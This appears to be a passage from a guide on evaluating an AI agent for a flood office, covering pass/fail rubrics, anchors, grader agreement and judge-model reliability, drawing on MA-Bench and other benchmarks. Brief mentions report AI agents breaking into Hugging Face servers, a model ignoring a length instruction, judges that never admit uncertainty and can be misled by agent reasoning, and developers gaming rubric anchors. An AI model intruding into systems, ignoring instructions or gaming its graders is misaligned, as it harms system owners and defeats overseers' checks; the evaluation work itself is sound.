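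The four ratings are still in use. They appear in HSEEP's *After-Action Report/Improvement Plan (AAR/IP)* template (2020) and in the US Transportation Research Board's *Exercise Evaluation Guide Template* (2026), in which evaluators rate every critical task separately. In June 2026 FEMA applied to extend its approval for the after-action form, according to the Federal Register notice.

However, old ratings can't serve as the human comparison for the agent. They describe a whole team over several hours, while a test case covers one decision. They also depend on the type of exercise, because the same scale is used for sessions in which staff only discuss a response. The *Emergency Services Sector-Specific Tabletop Exercise After Action Report/Improvement Plan Template* (2024), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), uses it this way.

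The US Army evaluates training tasks with both a checklist and an overall rating. The Army's *Training fact sheet* (2024) describes training and evaluation outlines, which break a task such as a company attack into steps. An evaluator marks each step GO if the unit did it correctly, NO GO if it did not, or records that the step did not apply or was not evaluated. Steps labeled "critical" get special consideration. The evaluator then rates the whole task as trained, practiced or untrained, based on opinion rather than a count of GOs. The commander weighs that rating with other evidence before judging the unit's proficiency. The Army issued a new training circular on the outlines in August 2025, and its *TMD publishes fourth TC in series* (2025) shows that evaluators still mark each step and measure as successful or unsuccessful, with separate labels for critical measures and those that concern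 leaders.

The Army's experience shows how such lists can fail in practice. Foo (2019), in *Training and Evaluation Outlines (T&EO)*, recounts earlier research at the Joint Readiness Training Center, where units practise against a simulated enemy. Evaluators there rated more than 70% of company tasks "untrained", so the ratings were no use for telling units apart. Evaluators found the outlines too detailed and often filled them in long after the event. Units also did not always carry out the steps in the listed order. The center eventually gave up its database of results.

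Foo also gave a questionnaire to 106 officers and sergeants. Only about 40% of those who answered reported using the outlines at least 60% of the time. Respondents had no clear preference between GO/NO GO (pass/fail) and a numerical scale for the main steps, but strongly preferred GO/NO GO for the smaller measures within each step. These preferences don't show which method is more accurate, but they fit the idea that pass/fail suits narrow questions better than broad ones. Foo argues that step-by-step lists work very well for assembling a weapon but poorly for teamwork, which depends on leadership and how people interact. The flood office can avoid part of this problem by listing what a good proposal must contain and letting the agent work in any order.

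### Writing pass/fail items

*MA-Bench*, released in October 2026 by researchers at Scale AI and Data Machines, is the most detailed public example of pass/fail scoring for operational planning. It tests mission analysis, the step in US military planning in which a staff defines the problem before anyone proposes a solution. Each of its ten scenarios contains ten to twelve documents, some of them incomplete or contradictory. The AI system has to write a brief covering the tasks, constraints, assumptions, risks and decisions ahead, among other things. There is no single correct brief, so Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues grade each one on a list of pass/fail items, with 74 to 170 items per scenario and 1,257 in total. Experts wrote the items, qualified planners reviewed them, and the researchers froze them before testing.

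Every item has to meet six requirements. The table applies them to the flood case.

| Requirement | An item that breaks it | A better item |
|---|---|---|
| One claim or action | Sends boats both ways and warns the neighbouring district | Two separate items |
| Pass or fail | How well does the proposal use the reserve? | Does it keep at least one boat in reserve? |
| Visible in the answer | Did the agent consider the school? | Does the proposal assign a boat to the school or explain why not? |
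| Based on a cited source | Follows good practice | Follows the care-home rule in section 4 of the district's flood plan |
| Gradable without the case file | Gives the right number of residents | States that the care home has 42 residents |
| No duplicates | One item on boats sent west, another on boats for the school | Keep only one of them |

Rubric authors must not award points for good prose, ask vaguely whether a brief is complete, or write an item that a system could satisfy by copying an obvious passage.

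These requirements are hard to follow consistently. One *MA-Bench* item asks whether the brief names the partners in an operation, and a brief passes only if it names seven governments and the UN refugee agency. A brief that names six of the seven governments gets the same zero as one that names none. The single item could be defended as one complete fact from one table, but a developer who sees only "fail" would not know how close the system came. Splitting the item into eight, one per partner, would show this but would make one table count eight times.

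Limiting items to what graders can see in the brief also leaves out the agent's actions. The flood agent could write an excellent proposal and then place its hold on the wrong boats. The office needs some items on the state of the equipment register after the run, and a program can grade most of these.

Each item in *MA-Bench* also belongs to one of three tiers, depending on where the answer comes from. Tier 1 answers are stated in one document. In a scenario about an invented crisis in Cuba, for example, the brief must report that the president has declared a no-fly zone. Tier 2 answers require the system to combine several facts. Tier 3 answers appear in no document, so the system has to infer them. For example, the brief must recognize that planning for regime change could undermine an operation to protect civilians. The tiers contain 400, 406 and 451 items, respectively.

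In the flood case, a Tier 1 item might test whether the agent notices that the care home has requested help. A Tier 2 item might test whether it adds up the requests and sees that they require more than four boats. A Tier 3 item might test whether it concludes that boats sent east could be cut off, which no message mentions. Without these labels, an office could write 12 items that all test reading and be unable to tell from the total score that none test judgment.

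Each item also has a signed weight. A critically important item is worth 9, an important one 5 and a slightly important one 2. The rubric lists specific errors too, weighted −5 if they are "detrimental" and −9 if they are "critically detrimental". In one scenario, the intelligence summary attributes an attack to an Iranian proxy with moderate confidence, and a brief that treats the attribution as confirmed contains a critically detrimental error.

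Items about errors are easy to word badly. In *MA-Bench*, "pass" on such an item means that the error is present, the opposite of what most readers expect. The researchers worded 13 of these items the other way round and had to correct them before grading the benchmark's briefs. The flood office could avoid the confusion by labelling the answers "error made" and "error not made".

### Anchoring examples

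Even a narrow question leaves some answers hard to score. If the item asks whether the proposal warns about Mill Bridge, graders may not know whether a remark that engineers are inspecting the bridge counts. An anchoring example resolves this by showing them a sample answer with its agreed score.

Much of the method for building anchors comes from staff appraisal. Patricia Smith and Lorne Kendall described it in *Retranslation of Expectations* (1963), which dealt with rating nurses. It produces a behaviourally anchored rating scale, whose levels are marked by descriptions of observable behaviour instead of words such as "good" or "average". Foo reported that Army researchers were developing five-point scales of this kind for the main steps of their outlines.

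The flood office could follow the same procedure. People who know the work first collect incidents, which are short descriptions of something a person did that was effective or ineffective. Exercise logs are a good source of incidents, such as an officer telephoning the highways department before sending boats over a bridge. The group then sorts the incidents into aspects of performance, such as "handling uncertain information" and "keeping resources for later".

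A second group then receives the incidents in random order, without the first group's sorting, and assigns each one to an aspect. Smith and Kendall called this retranslation, by analogy with translating a text back into its original language to check the translation. If nine of ten officers put the telephone call under "handling uncertain information", it stays. If five officers put splitting the pumps among three depots under "keeping resources for later" and the other five put it under "allocating to need", that incident is dropped because graders would disagree about what it illustrates.

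Experts next rate each surviving incident on the scale, say from 1 to 7. The average gives its position, and the spread shows whether the experts agree. If the telephone call gets ratings between 5 and 7 with an average of 6, it can serve as the anchor for level 6. If half the experts rate another incident 2 and the other half rate it 6, it can't serve as an anchor, even if everybody sorted it the same way. The office should still look into it, because the officers probably disagree about policy, which a rubric can't settle.

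To adapt the method for AI, the office should add incidents from trial runs of agents, because incidents from exercises show how people succeed and fail, and an agent may fail differently. For example, an agent may write a well-organized page that cites a source for every statement but misses the point, which tired officers seldom do. The office should run these trials only on cases it has already released to developers.

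A pass/fail item needs as much care as a scale. A clear pass and a clear fail show graders what the item is about, but graders would usually agree on those without examples. Borderline examples do more to help graders agree, and each one needs a verdict and a reason. Without the reason, graders can only judge whether a new answer resembles the example.

The main danger of anchors is that graders may reward answers for resembling them. If the passing example is long, names the bridge and cites a message, graders may start to reward length, names and citations. In *MA-Bench*, a brief by Claude Opus 5 cited three times the paragraph that lists the seven partner governments, but it referred to them only as "willing regional partners" without naming them. The brief failed the item, though a grader who had learned to look for citations would have passed it.

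The best protection is to keep the examples alike except for the feature that decides the verdict, and to have the irrelevant features suggest the wrong verdict in at least one of them. Here is a complete item for the 14:20 case.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the proposal warn the duty officer that a closure of Mill Bridge could affect the boats it sends east? |
| Facts for the grader | At 14:05 the highways department wrote that engineers were about to inspect the bridge. Boats going east must cross it. |
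| Pass | Links the boats sent east to the risk that the bridge closes |
| Fail | Leaves out the bridge, or reports the inspection without linking it to the boats |
| Tier and weight | Tier 3 (inferred); important, 5 points |
| Sources | Highways message, 14:05; district map |
| Clear pass | "Two boats east, one west, one in reserve. If Mill Bridge closes after the inspection, the eastern boats will be cut off." |
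| Clear fail | "Two boats east, one west, one in reserve. The care home comes first because its residents cannot leave on foot." |
| Borderline pass | "Two boats east, one west, one in reserve. Check that the bridge will stay open before the eastern boats leave." *Reason: the officer knows what to check and why it concerns the boats.* |
| Borderline fail | "Two boats east, one west, one in reserve. The highways department reported at 14:05 that engineers would inspect Mill Bridge. The care home and the school have both confirmed their requests." *Reason: the officer has to work out alone that the inspection matters for the boats.* |

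All four examples propose the same allocation, so graders can't take a sound allocation as a sign of a pass. Other items cover the allocation. The borderline fail is the longest of the four and the only one that gives a source and a time, while the borderline pass doesn't name the bridge. A grader who relies on these surface features will get both wrong. The office will notice this if it has new graders score the examples before seeing the verdicts.

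The experts gave this item 5 points rather than 9 because they had already accepted the allocation of two boats, one boat and a reserve without requiring a warning. A weight of 9 would have contradicted the range of answers they had accepted. The critical error in this case, leaving the care home with no boat, has its own item.

Writing four examples for every item would take far too much work, since 12 items in each of 240 cases would require 11,520 examples. But many items recur in different forms. For warnings about a bridge, a flooded road and a failing pump, graders must decide whether reporting a fact is enough, and one set of anchors can settle that question for all three. The office can then write specific anchors only where graders disagree in a trial. Anchors for held-out cases must stay as secret as the cases, since a developer who reads them can teach the agent to use phrases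 that pass.

### Combining items into a score

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues combine the weights as follows:

score = (weight of the positive items satisfied − weight of the errors made) ÷ total weight of the positive items.

A perfect brief scores 1. A brief that meets none of the criteria and makes none of the listed errors scores 0, and a score can fall below zero.

Suppose the rubric for one flood case has three critically important items worth 9 points each, three important items worth 5 each, and one slightly important item worth 2, for a total of 44. An agent misses one critically important item and one important item, so it earns 30 points. It also makes an error that deducts 5 points, so its score is (30 − 5) ÷ 44, or about 0.57.

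Suppose another agent satisfies every positive item but also makes a critical error with a 9-point penalty. It scores (44 − 9) ÷ 44, or about 0.80. This agent looks much better than the first, although its otherwise complete proposal may leave the care home with no boat.

The problem grows with the length of the rubric. *MA-Bench* has 484 critically important, 536 important and 80 slightly important items, which give a total positive weight of 7,196, or about 720 per scenario. One critically detrimental error therefore lowers the score by about 9 ÷ 720, or 0.0125, in an average scenario. A brief that satisfied everything else would still score almost 0.99, so the formula contradicts the rubric's definition of a critically detrimental error as one that partial credit must not offset.

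In the published results, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 made an average of 5.0 listed errors per brief, 2.7 of them critical, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made 3.1, 1.4 of them critical. Their weighted scores were nearly equal, at 0.481 and 0.485, because Kimi K3 satisfied slightly more of the positive items. An organization choosing between them on the score alone would miss that Kimi K3 made almost twice as many critical errors. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues therefore report the number of errors beside the score.

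Raising the penalty from 9 to 90 would not solve the problem, because an agent could still offset the error with points from other criteria if the rubric were long enough. The minimum standard's limit on critical errors therefore has to apply separately from the average score.

In *MA-Bench*, ranking the twenty models by weighted score gives nearly the same order as ranking them by the plain share of correct items, with a rank correlation of 0.99. But the flood office also needs a pass mark, and the weights can affect whether an agent reaches it. If the office had given critically important items 15 points instead of 9, the first agent in the example would have scored 37 ÷ 62, or about 0.60. With a pass mark of 0.58, the choice of weights alone would decide whether that agent passes.

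The unweighted share of correct items also counts every avoided error as a correct item. Because 157 of the 1,257 items are errors, a blank page would get 12.5% of the items right, while its weighted score would be 0.

### What the models achieved on MA-Bench

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested twenty models. Each model received all the documents in one prompt and wrote at least three briefs per scenario. The researchers compared an AI model's grading with that of four planners, then used the AI model to grade the briefs. The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right and had a weighted score of 0.574. xAI's Grok 4.6 was second with 0.540, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was third with 0.514, and the lowest score was 0.302. With only ten scenarios, each score is uncertain by about ±0.08, so the results distinguish the highest-scoring models from the lowest, but not models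 ranked next to each other.

Pass rates fell as the answers required more inference. The sixteen models in the main comparison passed 58% of items on facts stated in one document, 49% of those that combined several facts and 33% of those that required the model to infer a conclusion. The order was the same for every model. The models satisfied 72% of the items on constraints but only 31% of those on what the commander still needed to know before deciding. These gaps are a reason for the flood office to include enough items like the one on Mill Bridge, since a rubric made up mostly of stated facts would make an agent look better than it is.

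About 60% of the failures on positive items were omissions and fewer than 2% were incorrect or unsupported statements, but this doesn't show that the models rarely make false statements. The figures come from a keyword search of the grader's explanations, which left 28% of the failures unclassified. They also partly reflect the rubric's design. An item that asks whether a brief contains something will usually fail because the thing is absent, and an invented fact doesn't lower the score unless it makes the brief fail an item. When the rubric did list a specific error, the models made it more than a quarter of the time. The average brief contained about four listed errors, two of them critical.

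A list of required items also rewards length, because a longer answer is likely to satisfy more of them and padding carries no penalty. The researchers therefore told the models to stay within 3,000 words and discarded any text beyond that. With the limit, scores correlated only weakly with length (a rank correlation of 0.26). Without it, the correlation was 0.70, the average score rose by about 0.10, and Claude Opus 5 moved from third place to first with 0.699. It had exceeded the limit in 27 of its 30 briefs, so its lower score in the main test partly reflects a failure to follow the instruction. The flood office needs a much tighter limit, perhaps 150 words, because a duty officer will not read eight pages while a river is rising.

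The researchers also needed a rule for scoring refusals. Anthropic's content filter cut off nine of Claude Fable 5.1's 50 briefs, and they graded the fragments as they stood. The model scored 0.428 with those briefs included and 0.510 without them. Including them is right for an organization that would depend on the system, since an unfinished plan is of little use. The higher score is more useful to someone who wants to know how well the model plans when it does answer.

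These scores cannot show whether the models plan well enough to be useful. The planners graded briefs but wrote none, because a planning team needs a week or more for each one. Nobody knows whether a competent staff would get 65% of the items right or 95%. If experienced planners also left out a third of the items under a 3,000-word limit, 62% would be impressive, and some of the items might be less necessary than the rubric implies. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that a higher score means a better analysis. Showing this would require experts to read whole briefs alongside the documents and judge them without the rubric.

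The benchmark also covers only the first step of one country's planning process, and it uses invented documents because real ones are too sensitive. Three of its four authors work for Scale AI, which has a commercial interest in military planning tools and would benefit if customers adopted the benchmark as a standard. The researchers have published the documents, rubrics, briefs and individual verdicts, so outsiders can check the grading and dispute particular items.

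The flood office can make the human comparison that *MA-Bench* lacks. An officer needs perhaps ten minutes to answer a case like the one at 14:20, so five officers could each answer 60 cases in ten hours. Graders should score the officers' answers alongside the agent's, without knowing which are which. If good officers regularly fail an item, the office should ask whether the item is necessary before it counts the failure against the agent's score.

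## Checking human and AI graders

Graders may score even a carefully written item differently. Suppose the flood agent's proposal tells crews to "check conditions on the eastern route before setting out". A lenient grader passes the item on Mill Bridge because the bridge is on that route, while a strict one fails it. The item is worth 5 of the case's 44 points, so this disagreement changes the score by 0.11.

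A judge model, an AI model that applies the rubric in place of a person, affects scores in the same way. When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had three judge models grade the same set of briefs, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.53 with one judge and 0.64 with another. With a pass mark of 0.60, the choice of judge would have decided whether it passed. Epstein (2026) concludes in *Thumb on the scale* that a score on open-ended work measures the work and the judge together. The flood office therefore has to test its graders before trusting their scores.

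### Percentage agreement and kappa

Suppose two retired duty officers, A and B, separately grade the bridge item in 100 proposals.

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 50 | 15 | 65 |
| A fails | 10 | 25 | 35 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Percentage agreement is the share of proposals on which the two graders give the same verdict, here (50 + 25) ÷ 100, or 0.75. But they would sometimes agree even if they ignored the proposals and passed or failed the item at random. If each grader kept the same pass rate, both would pass the item in 0.65 × 0.60 = 0.39 of cases and both would fail it in 0.35 × 0.40 = 0.14, so chance alone would produce agreement of 0.53.

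Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa here is (0.75 − 0.53) ÷ (1 − 0.53), or about 0.47. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. With only 100 verdicts, this kappa is uncertain by about ±0.18.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most for rare events such as critical errors. Suppose officers A and B review 100 proposals. Both find no critical error in 94 proposals, and both find a critical error in one. Only A finds one in three others, and only B finds one in the remaining two. They agree on 95% of the proposals, but kappa is only 0.26, because they agree on only one of the six proposals in which either found a critical error. If they agreed on one more, kappa would be 0.48. The office should therefore publish all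 four counts, because neither percentage agreement nor kappa shows how few errors the figure depends on.

For more than two graders, researchers often use Fleiss' kappa, published in 1971. It compares the average agreement across all pairs of graders with the agreement expected from the overall shares of passes and fails.

### Calibrating the graders

The officers' kappa of 0.47 is a reason to find out why they disagree. Calibration starts with blind double grading, where both officers grade every answer without seeing each other's verdicts or knowing who wrote it. They also write down a reason for each verdict, so that the more senior officer can't simply persuade the other to change a verdict later. The sample should come from cases that developers have already seen and include some deliberately bad proposals, since a random sample may contain almost no critical errors.

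The officers then discuss the 25 disagreements. One officer passed 15 of these proposals and the other passed the remaining 10, which suggests that they understand the item differently. If A were simply more lenient, A would have passed nearly all of them. If 18 of the 25 proposals mention "the eastern route" without naming the bridge, the office can settle those by adding a borderline example to the anchors. Other disagreements may be slips, such as a missed sentence, and need no change to the rubric. If the officers disagree about what a good proposal should do, the office has to settle its policy first.

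After revising the item, the officers need to grade a fresh sample, because they have already agreed on verdicts for the old answers and would mostly be remembering them. Suppose that in the next 100 proposals they both pass 52 and both fail 36, while A alone passes 7 and B alone passes 5. Agreement rises to 0.88 and kappa to about 0.75. If kappa had hardly moved after several rounds, the office would have to split the item or stop counting it towards the pass mark.

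Calibrated graders can still make the same mistake. Epstein cites a 2026 audit of rubrics by Roy and colleagues, which found that high agreement between graders does not make a rubric hard to exploit. If two officers both reward proposals for citing messages, they will agree with each other, and an agent that cites everything will score well with both. The deliberately bad proposals also help reveal shared mistakes, because the office knows the right verdict in advance.

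A full test of the agent requires 2,880 verdicts, one for each of 12 items in 240 cases. At half a minute each, they take an officer 24 hours, and the office wants to repeat the test after every change. A judge model could do most of this work, but it has to go through the same checks as a person.

### Four planners and three judge models

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues checked their judge model before using it to grade *MA-Bench*. Four planners with credentials in joint military education each judged the same 190 items, 19 in each of ten briefs. Like the judge model, they had the rubric and the briefs but not the documents the briefs were based on.

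The planners agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42. Kappas for individual pairs ranged from 0.30 to 0.60, and the planners split two against two on 26 of the 190 verdicts. So qualified people can disagree often even when every item defines a pass and a fail. This also limits how well anyone can check a judge model, since there may be no settled verdict to compare it with.

To be admitted, a judge model had to meet two conditions on the 164 verdicts that had a majority. Its kappa with the majority had to be at least 0.43, the planners' average kappa with one another, and its F1 score for failed items had to be at least 0.80. F1 is high only if the judge finds most of the items the planners failed and rarely fails an item they passed.

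| Candidate judge | Agreement with majority | Kappa | F1 for failed items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, strict instructions | 78.0% | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.6, softer instructions | 73.2% | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.6% | 0.43 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.1% | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.6% | 0.34 | 0.66 |

Only GPT-5.6 with strict instructions passed. But comparing the judge's kappa of 0.54 against the planners' majority with the planners' 0.43 against one another favors the judge, because a majority of four is steadier than any one planner and leaving out the 26 ties removes some of the hardest verdicts. Against individual planners, the judge's average kappa was 0.40, slightly below the planners' own 0.43. Against the majority of the other three planners, the average planner had a kappa of 0.52 and the judge 0.46. The judge therefore performed a little worse than a typical planner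 but within the planners' range, and it is still useful because fatigue doesn't affect its grading.

Gemini 3.1 Pro then regraded every brief and gave the same verdict on 84.0% of about 132,000 items, with a kappa of 0.68. Claude Opus 5 graded a subset of 216 briefs as a third judge. All three judges ranked the models in nearly the same order, and none favored its own developer's models by more than 0.03. The judge models agreed with one another more than the planners did, although neither Gemini nor Claude had met the admission conditions. The judge models may interpret text in similar ways that planners don't.

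The second and third judges were also more lenient by a roughly constant amount. This hardly affects a ranking, but it can change which agents pass a fixed mark. The flood office should therefore choose its judge before setting its pass mark, and use that mark only with that judge.

The judge was least reliable on the verdicts that matter most for a stop rule, which blocks deployment after a critical error. Its agreement with the planners' majority verdict (kappa) was between 0.49 and 0.83 on items that a good brief should satisfy, but only 0.37 on harmful errors and 0.21 on critically harmful ones. The last two figures are very uncertain because they come from only 20 and 22 verdicts.

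The published percentages are detailed enough to reconstruct the 22 verdicts on critical errors. A majority of the planners found an error in two cases. The judge reported errors in both of those and in eight others where the majority found none. If the planners were right, the published average of about two critical errors per brief is too high.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the confusing meaning of "pass" on items about errors. Some graders may have recorded the opposite of what they meant. The graders' notes support this explanation, and the planners also agreed less with one another on these items. But the researchers don't report repeating the expert grading with the corrected wording, so the explanation remains untested.

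The flood office should therefore not let a judge model apply the stop rule alone. An officer should check every critical error the judge reports and a sample of the proposals in which it reports none. The 22 verdicts provide almost no evidence of how often the judge misses a critical error, because the planners found only two. The office can learn more by testing the judge on 50 proposals with known critical errors. If it catches all 50, the office can be about 95% confident that the judge misses fewer than 6% of errors of that kind.

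### How much freedom a judge should have

Wargame umpires have dealt with a similar problem for two centuries, because nobody can look up whether an invented attack would have succeeded. In the 1820s, players of Kriegsspiel, an early wargame, settled moves with tables and dice. By the 1870s many umpires relied on their own judgment because the rules were too slow. Current handbooks describe both methods and a mixed one in which an umpire may change the result the rules give.

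Epstein compared these methods in an October 2026 preprint, using 378 player actions from nine games of an AI-refereed exercise. The exercise was about the July 2026 incident in which AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Each player states an action's chance of success and gives arguments for and against it. The adjudicator sets a difficulty and a bonus or penalty. The action succeeds if the roll of a 20-sided die, plus the bonus or minus the penalty, reaches the difficulty.

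Under fixed rules, a formula converts the player's stated odds into a difficulty, and the numbers of arguments for and against determine most of the bonus or penalty. Under adjustable rules, a judge model starts from the formula and can make limited changes if it gives a reason. Under free judgment, the judge model sets the difficulty itself. The fourth method takes the median of rulings from four judge models, each from a different developer.

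Epstein kept the original die rolls, so any change in outcome could only come from the adjudicator. In one example, a player claims a 60% chance of success and rolls 10. The formula sets a difficulty of 9 and a bonus of 2, so the action succeeds with a total of 12. Gemini 3.1 Pro, using free judgment, sets the difficulty at 12 with no bonus, so the same action fails.

He then had each judge rule on the same actions again.

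| Outcomes that changed | Adjustable rules | Free judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, run again | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, run again | 6.1% | 13.5% |
| Opus replaced by Gemini | 7.7% | 17.5% |

Replacing one judge model with the other changed only about three percentage points more of the judgments than the judges' own inconsistency would explain, and nine games are too few to confirm even that difference. The amount of freedom the judge had affected consistency more than which of the two models was used.

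Under the fixed rules, 271 actions succeeded, and under the panel, 279 did. The totals differ by only 8, but the panel changed 40 outcomes, 24 from failure to success and 16 from success to failure. Similarly, an agent's average score could stay steady while its graders disagreed about which cases it had failed. That disagreement would matter to the flood office because a failed dam-release case is a very different problem from a failed request for sandbags.

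Epstein also tested whether disagreement within the panel would reveal the doubtful rulings, but the spread between the four judges had almost no correlation (0.02) with whether the outcome differed from the fixed rules. The judges could answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 rulings. An office that plans to send a case to a person whenever its judge model is unsure should first check whether the model ever reports being unsure.

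The experiment measures consistency but can't show whether the judgments are correct, because it has no answer key or human adjudicators to compare them with. A bad formula gives the same bad answer every time. Part of the result follows from the design, since a judge that starts from a fixed number has less room to vary. Epstein did the second runs six weeks after the first, so the models may have changed in between. He was also testing his own project's exercise software, and he has not tested whether the results apply to grading with a rubric.

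In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), a judge model used rubrics to grade the same agent runs twice, and 3.3% of 941 decisions changed. That is close to Epstein's results for adjustable rules, but the tasks were different and *SkillForgeBench* did not compare methods. Pass/fail items probably leave a judge less freedom than an overall rating out of 5 does. The flood office can check this by having its judge grade the same few hundred answers twice with each kind of rubric.

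### Judges that read an agent's steps

Grading an agent that acts through tools often means reading its trajectory, the full sequence of steps, tool calls and intermediate results in one run. Several recent benchmark papers report that judge models do this well. In *SkillForgeBench*, the judge agreed with a human on 96% of decisions, with a kappa of about 0.90. *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate mobile phones according to a user's preferences, reports 95.7% agreement on individual criteria and a kappa of 0.89. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), where the judge has notes listing the steps an agent should complete, kappas ranged from 0.84 to 0.92.

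These figures are much higher than the 0.54 for *MA-Bench*, probably because it is easier to judge whether a particular thing happened than whether a planner drew the right inference. They may also be somewhat too high. In *iPrefBench*, only one person graded each trajectory, so nobody knows how often human graders would have agreed. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* counted ambiguous cases as agreement with the judge.

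*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) found much weaker results. Six experts labelled 1,302 runs of agents using websites and discussed the ambiguous ones until they agreed on a label. A second expert also labelled a subset of the runs, and the two experts agreed on whether the agent had succeeded 89.3% of the time. None of the 12 judge models tested had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the runs each judge marked as successful had failed. These models are now more than a year old, so newer ones may do better.

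The websites' own automatic checks made the opposite mistake, failing runs that had succeeded. Their precision was 83.8%, but they recognized only 55.9% of the successful runs, often because they required exact wording. On one set of tasks, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded 42% of the time according to the experts, 50% according to a judge model and 26% according to the automatic checks. These results support using programs to grade the equipment register, where each fact has one correct value, and a judge to grade the wording of proposals.

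Long trajectories are particularly difficult to grade. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), judge models agreed well with people on narrow questions, such as whether a coding agent had read a certain file. They struggled to decide whether the agent had followed its instructions overall, because this required tracking its actions through a long log. Trajectories in *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) can have hundreds of steps, and some judge models returned errors because the input was too large. An agent's account of its reasoning can also mislead a judge.

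A judge's grading also depends on what it sees. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated customer-service desk and inserted a single fault into correct runs. In one kind of fault, the agent issued the right refund without first checking that the customer was eligible, so its final reply was the same as in the correct run. The equivalent for the flood agent would be placing a hold on a pump without checking whether a hospital had reserved it.

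A judge that saw only the customer's request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with such hidden faults, depending on the type of fault. This looks like partial success, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often. Its detection rate, measured as

share of faulty runs flagged − share of matching correct runs flagged,

was therefore zero. When the same model saw every step and had instructions to check each one, it flagged all of the hidden faults and none of 100 correct runs. It was still poor at checking the final reply, where it missed most of the promises that Mohammadi had invented. He used small models and artificial faults, so the percentages will not carry over to other agents. But the flood office can use the same method by inserting known faults into good runs and counting the alarms on both versions.

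A rubric also needs categories for the problems a judge finds. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied their own company's agent for ordering food and drink. Human reviewers found 23 defects in 100 test conversations, while the automatic release check failed none of the conversations. The judge model's notes often described the problems, but the rubric covered only the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalization. In a larger set of conversations, the judge wrote 114 notes about faulty order confirmations or shopping carts, and 113 of them ended up under tone of voice.

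The release check did not use the judge's scores, so even a correct heading would not have helped. It failed a conversation only if the software broke down or violated a fixed rule. The study covers one company's product, but others could easily make the same mistake. The flood office should submit a proposal with a known critical error and confirm that the system blocks it.

### Sensitivity to rubric wording

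A judge model may also respond to the wrong parts of a rubric. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a test with 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians. The researchers reversed the meaning of a criterion and left the conversation and the answer unchanged, so a judge that followed the criterion should have reversed its verdict. Google's Gemma did so in only 16.8% of cases and Meta's Llama in 32.2%. A small AI model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, but that is unlikely to explain such low rates.

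Changes that preserve meaning should not affect the verdict. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) tested this by reordering and paraphrasing rubrics. Scores shifted more with methods that gave the judge the raw rubric than with one that first converted it into a fixed scoring specification and adjusted the scores afterwards. The difference was smaller for short, simple rubrics, which is another reason to use narrow items.

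The flood office can run both tests on the bridge item. Every verdict should switch if the office changes the question from "Does the proposal warn about the bridge?" to "Does the proposal fail to warn about the bridge?", and no verdict should change if it only moves the item from third place to ninth. These tests need no human grading, so the office can repeat them whenever it changes its judge model.

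### What a grading report should disclose

Epstein proposes that anyone who uses AI judges publish a statement with eight parts. The table shows what the flood office's statement might contain, with invented results.

| What to disclose | The flood office's entry |
|---|---|
| How the judge decides | Pass/fail items with fixed conditions; unclear answers go to an officer |
| The judge | Exact model version, settings, instructions, surrounding software and dates of use |
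| The rubric | Full text and order of the items, or a version number for secret cases |
| Agreement between graders | All four counts for the two officers, and for the judge against the officers |
| The judge's share of the score | Programs grade items worth 33 of 44 points; the judge grades the other 11 |
| Human audit | Officers checked every reported critical error and 300 other verdicts, and overturned 14 of the 300 |
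| Verdicts behind each conclusion | The result for dam releases depends on 60 cases |
| Repeat run | The judge changed 3% of its verdicts when it graded the same answers again |

The judge's share of the score limits how much a bad judge can change it. In the flood office's example, a judge that got all of its items wrong could change the score by at most 11 ÷ 44, or 0.25, not counting penalties for errors. That could still move an agent across the pass mark.

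The fewer verdicts a conclusion rests on, the more easily a few changed verdicts could overturn it. One finding from Epstein's exercise depended on 15 verdicts, and the number of games supporting it changed every time he reran a judge. Another depended on 190 verdicts and changed in only one of four repeat runs.

Agreement figures need the most explanation. A survey of 24 papers on judge models by Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), cited by Epstein, found that the same verdicts can produce very different agreement figures depending on how researchers treat ties, invalid answers and refusals to judge. The office should state how it handles these cases. It should also report critical errors separately, since good agreement on hundreds of routine items can hide poor agreement on the few that would stop a deployment.

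Epstein filled in the statement for his own experiment and acknowledged that he had done no human audit and had not recorded the exact model versions or settings. The flood office would do better to draft its statement before grading begins, while it can still record these details.

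## Testing a single agent

Once its graders give consistent verdicts, the flood office can test the agent. At this stage the agent runs alone, on inputs that testers wrote, and no duty officer corrects its proposals. Testing the agent alone makes its own failures much easier to trace and reproduce, but it cannot reveal failures that arise between agents.

### Fixing the agent and logging its runs

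Before the first run, the office has to fix and record everything that could change the agent's behaviour, including the exact model version, the instructions, the tools and permissions, the limits on time and steps, and the contents of its memory. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds some that are easy to forget, such as the rules for recovering from an error and when a person takes over. If the office records only the model's name and the agent later does worse, nobody will know whether a new instruction or a new tool caused the decline.

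Every run must start from the same state. If the agent places a hold on pump 4 in the first run and the hold is still in the register when the second begins, the second run is a different test. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes a test environment, Thinkingbox, that restores its databases before each attempt and runs each attempt in a separate session, so that changes made in one are not visible in another.

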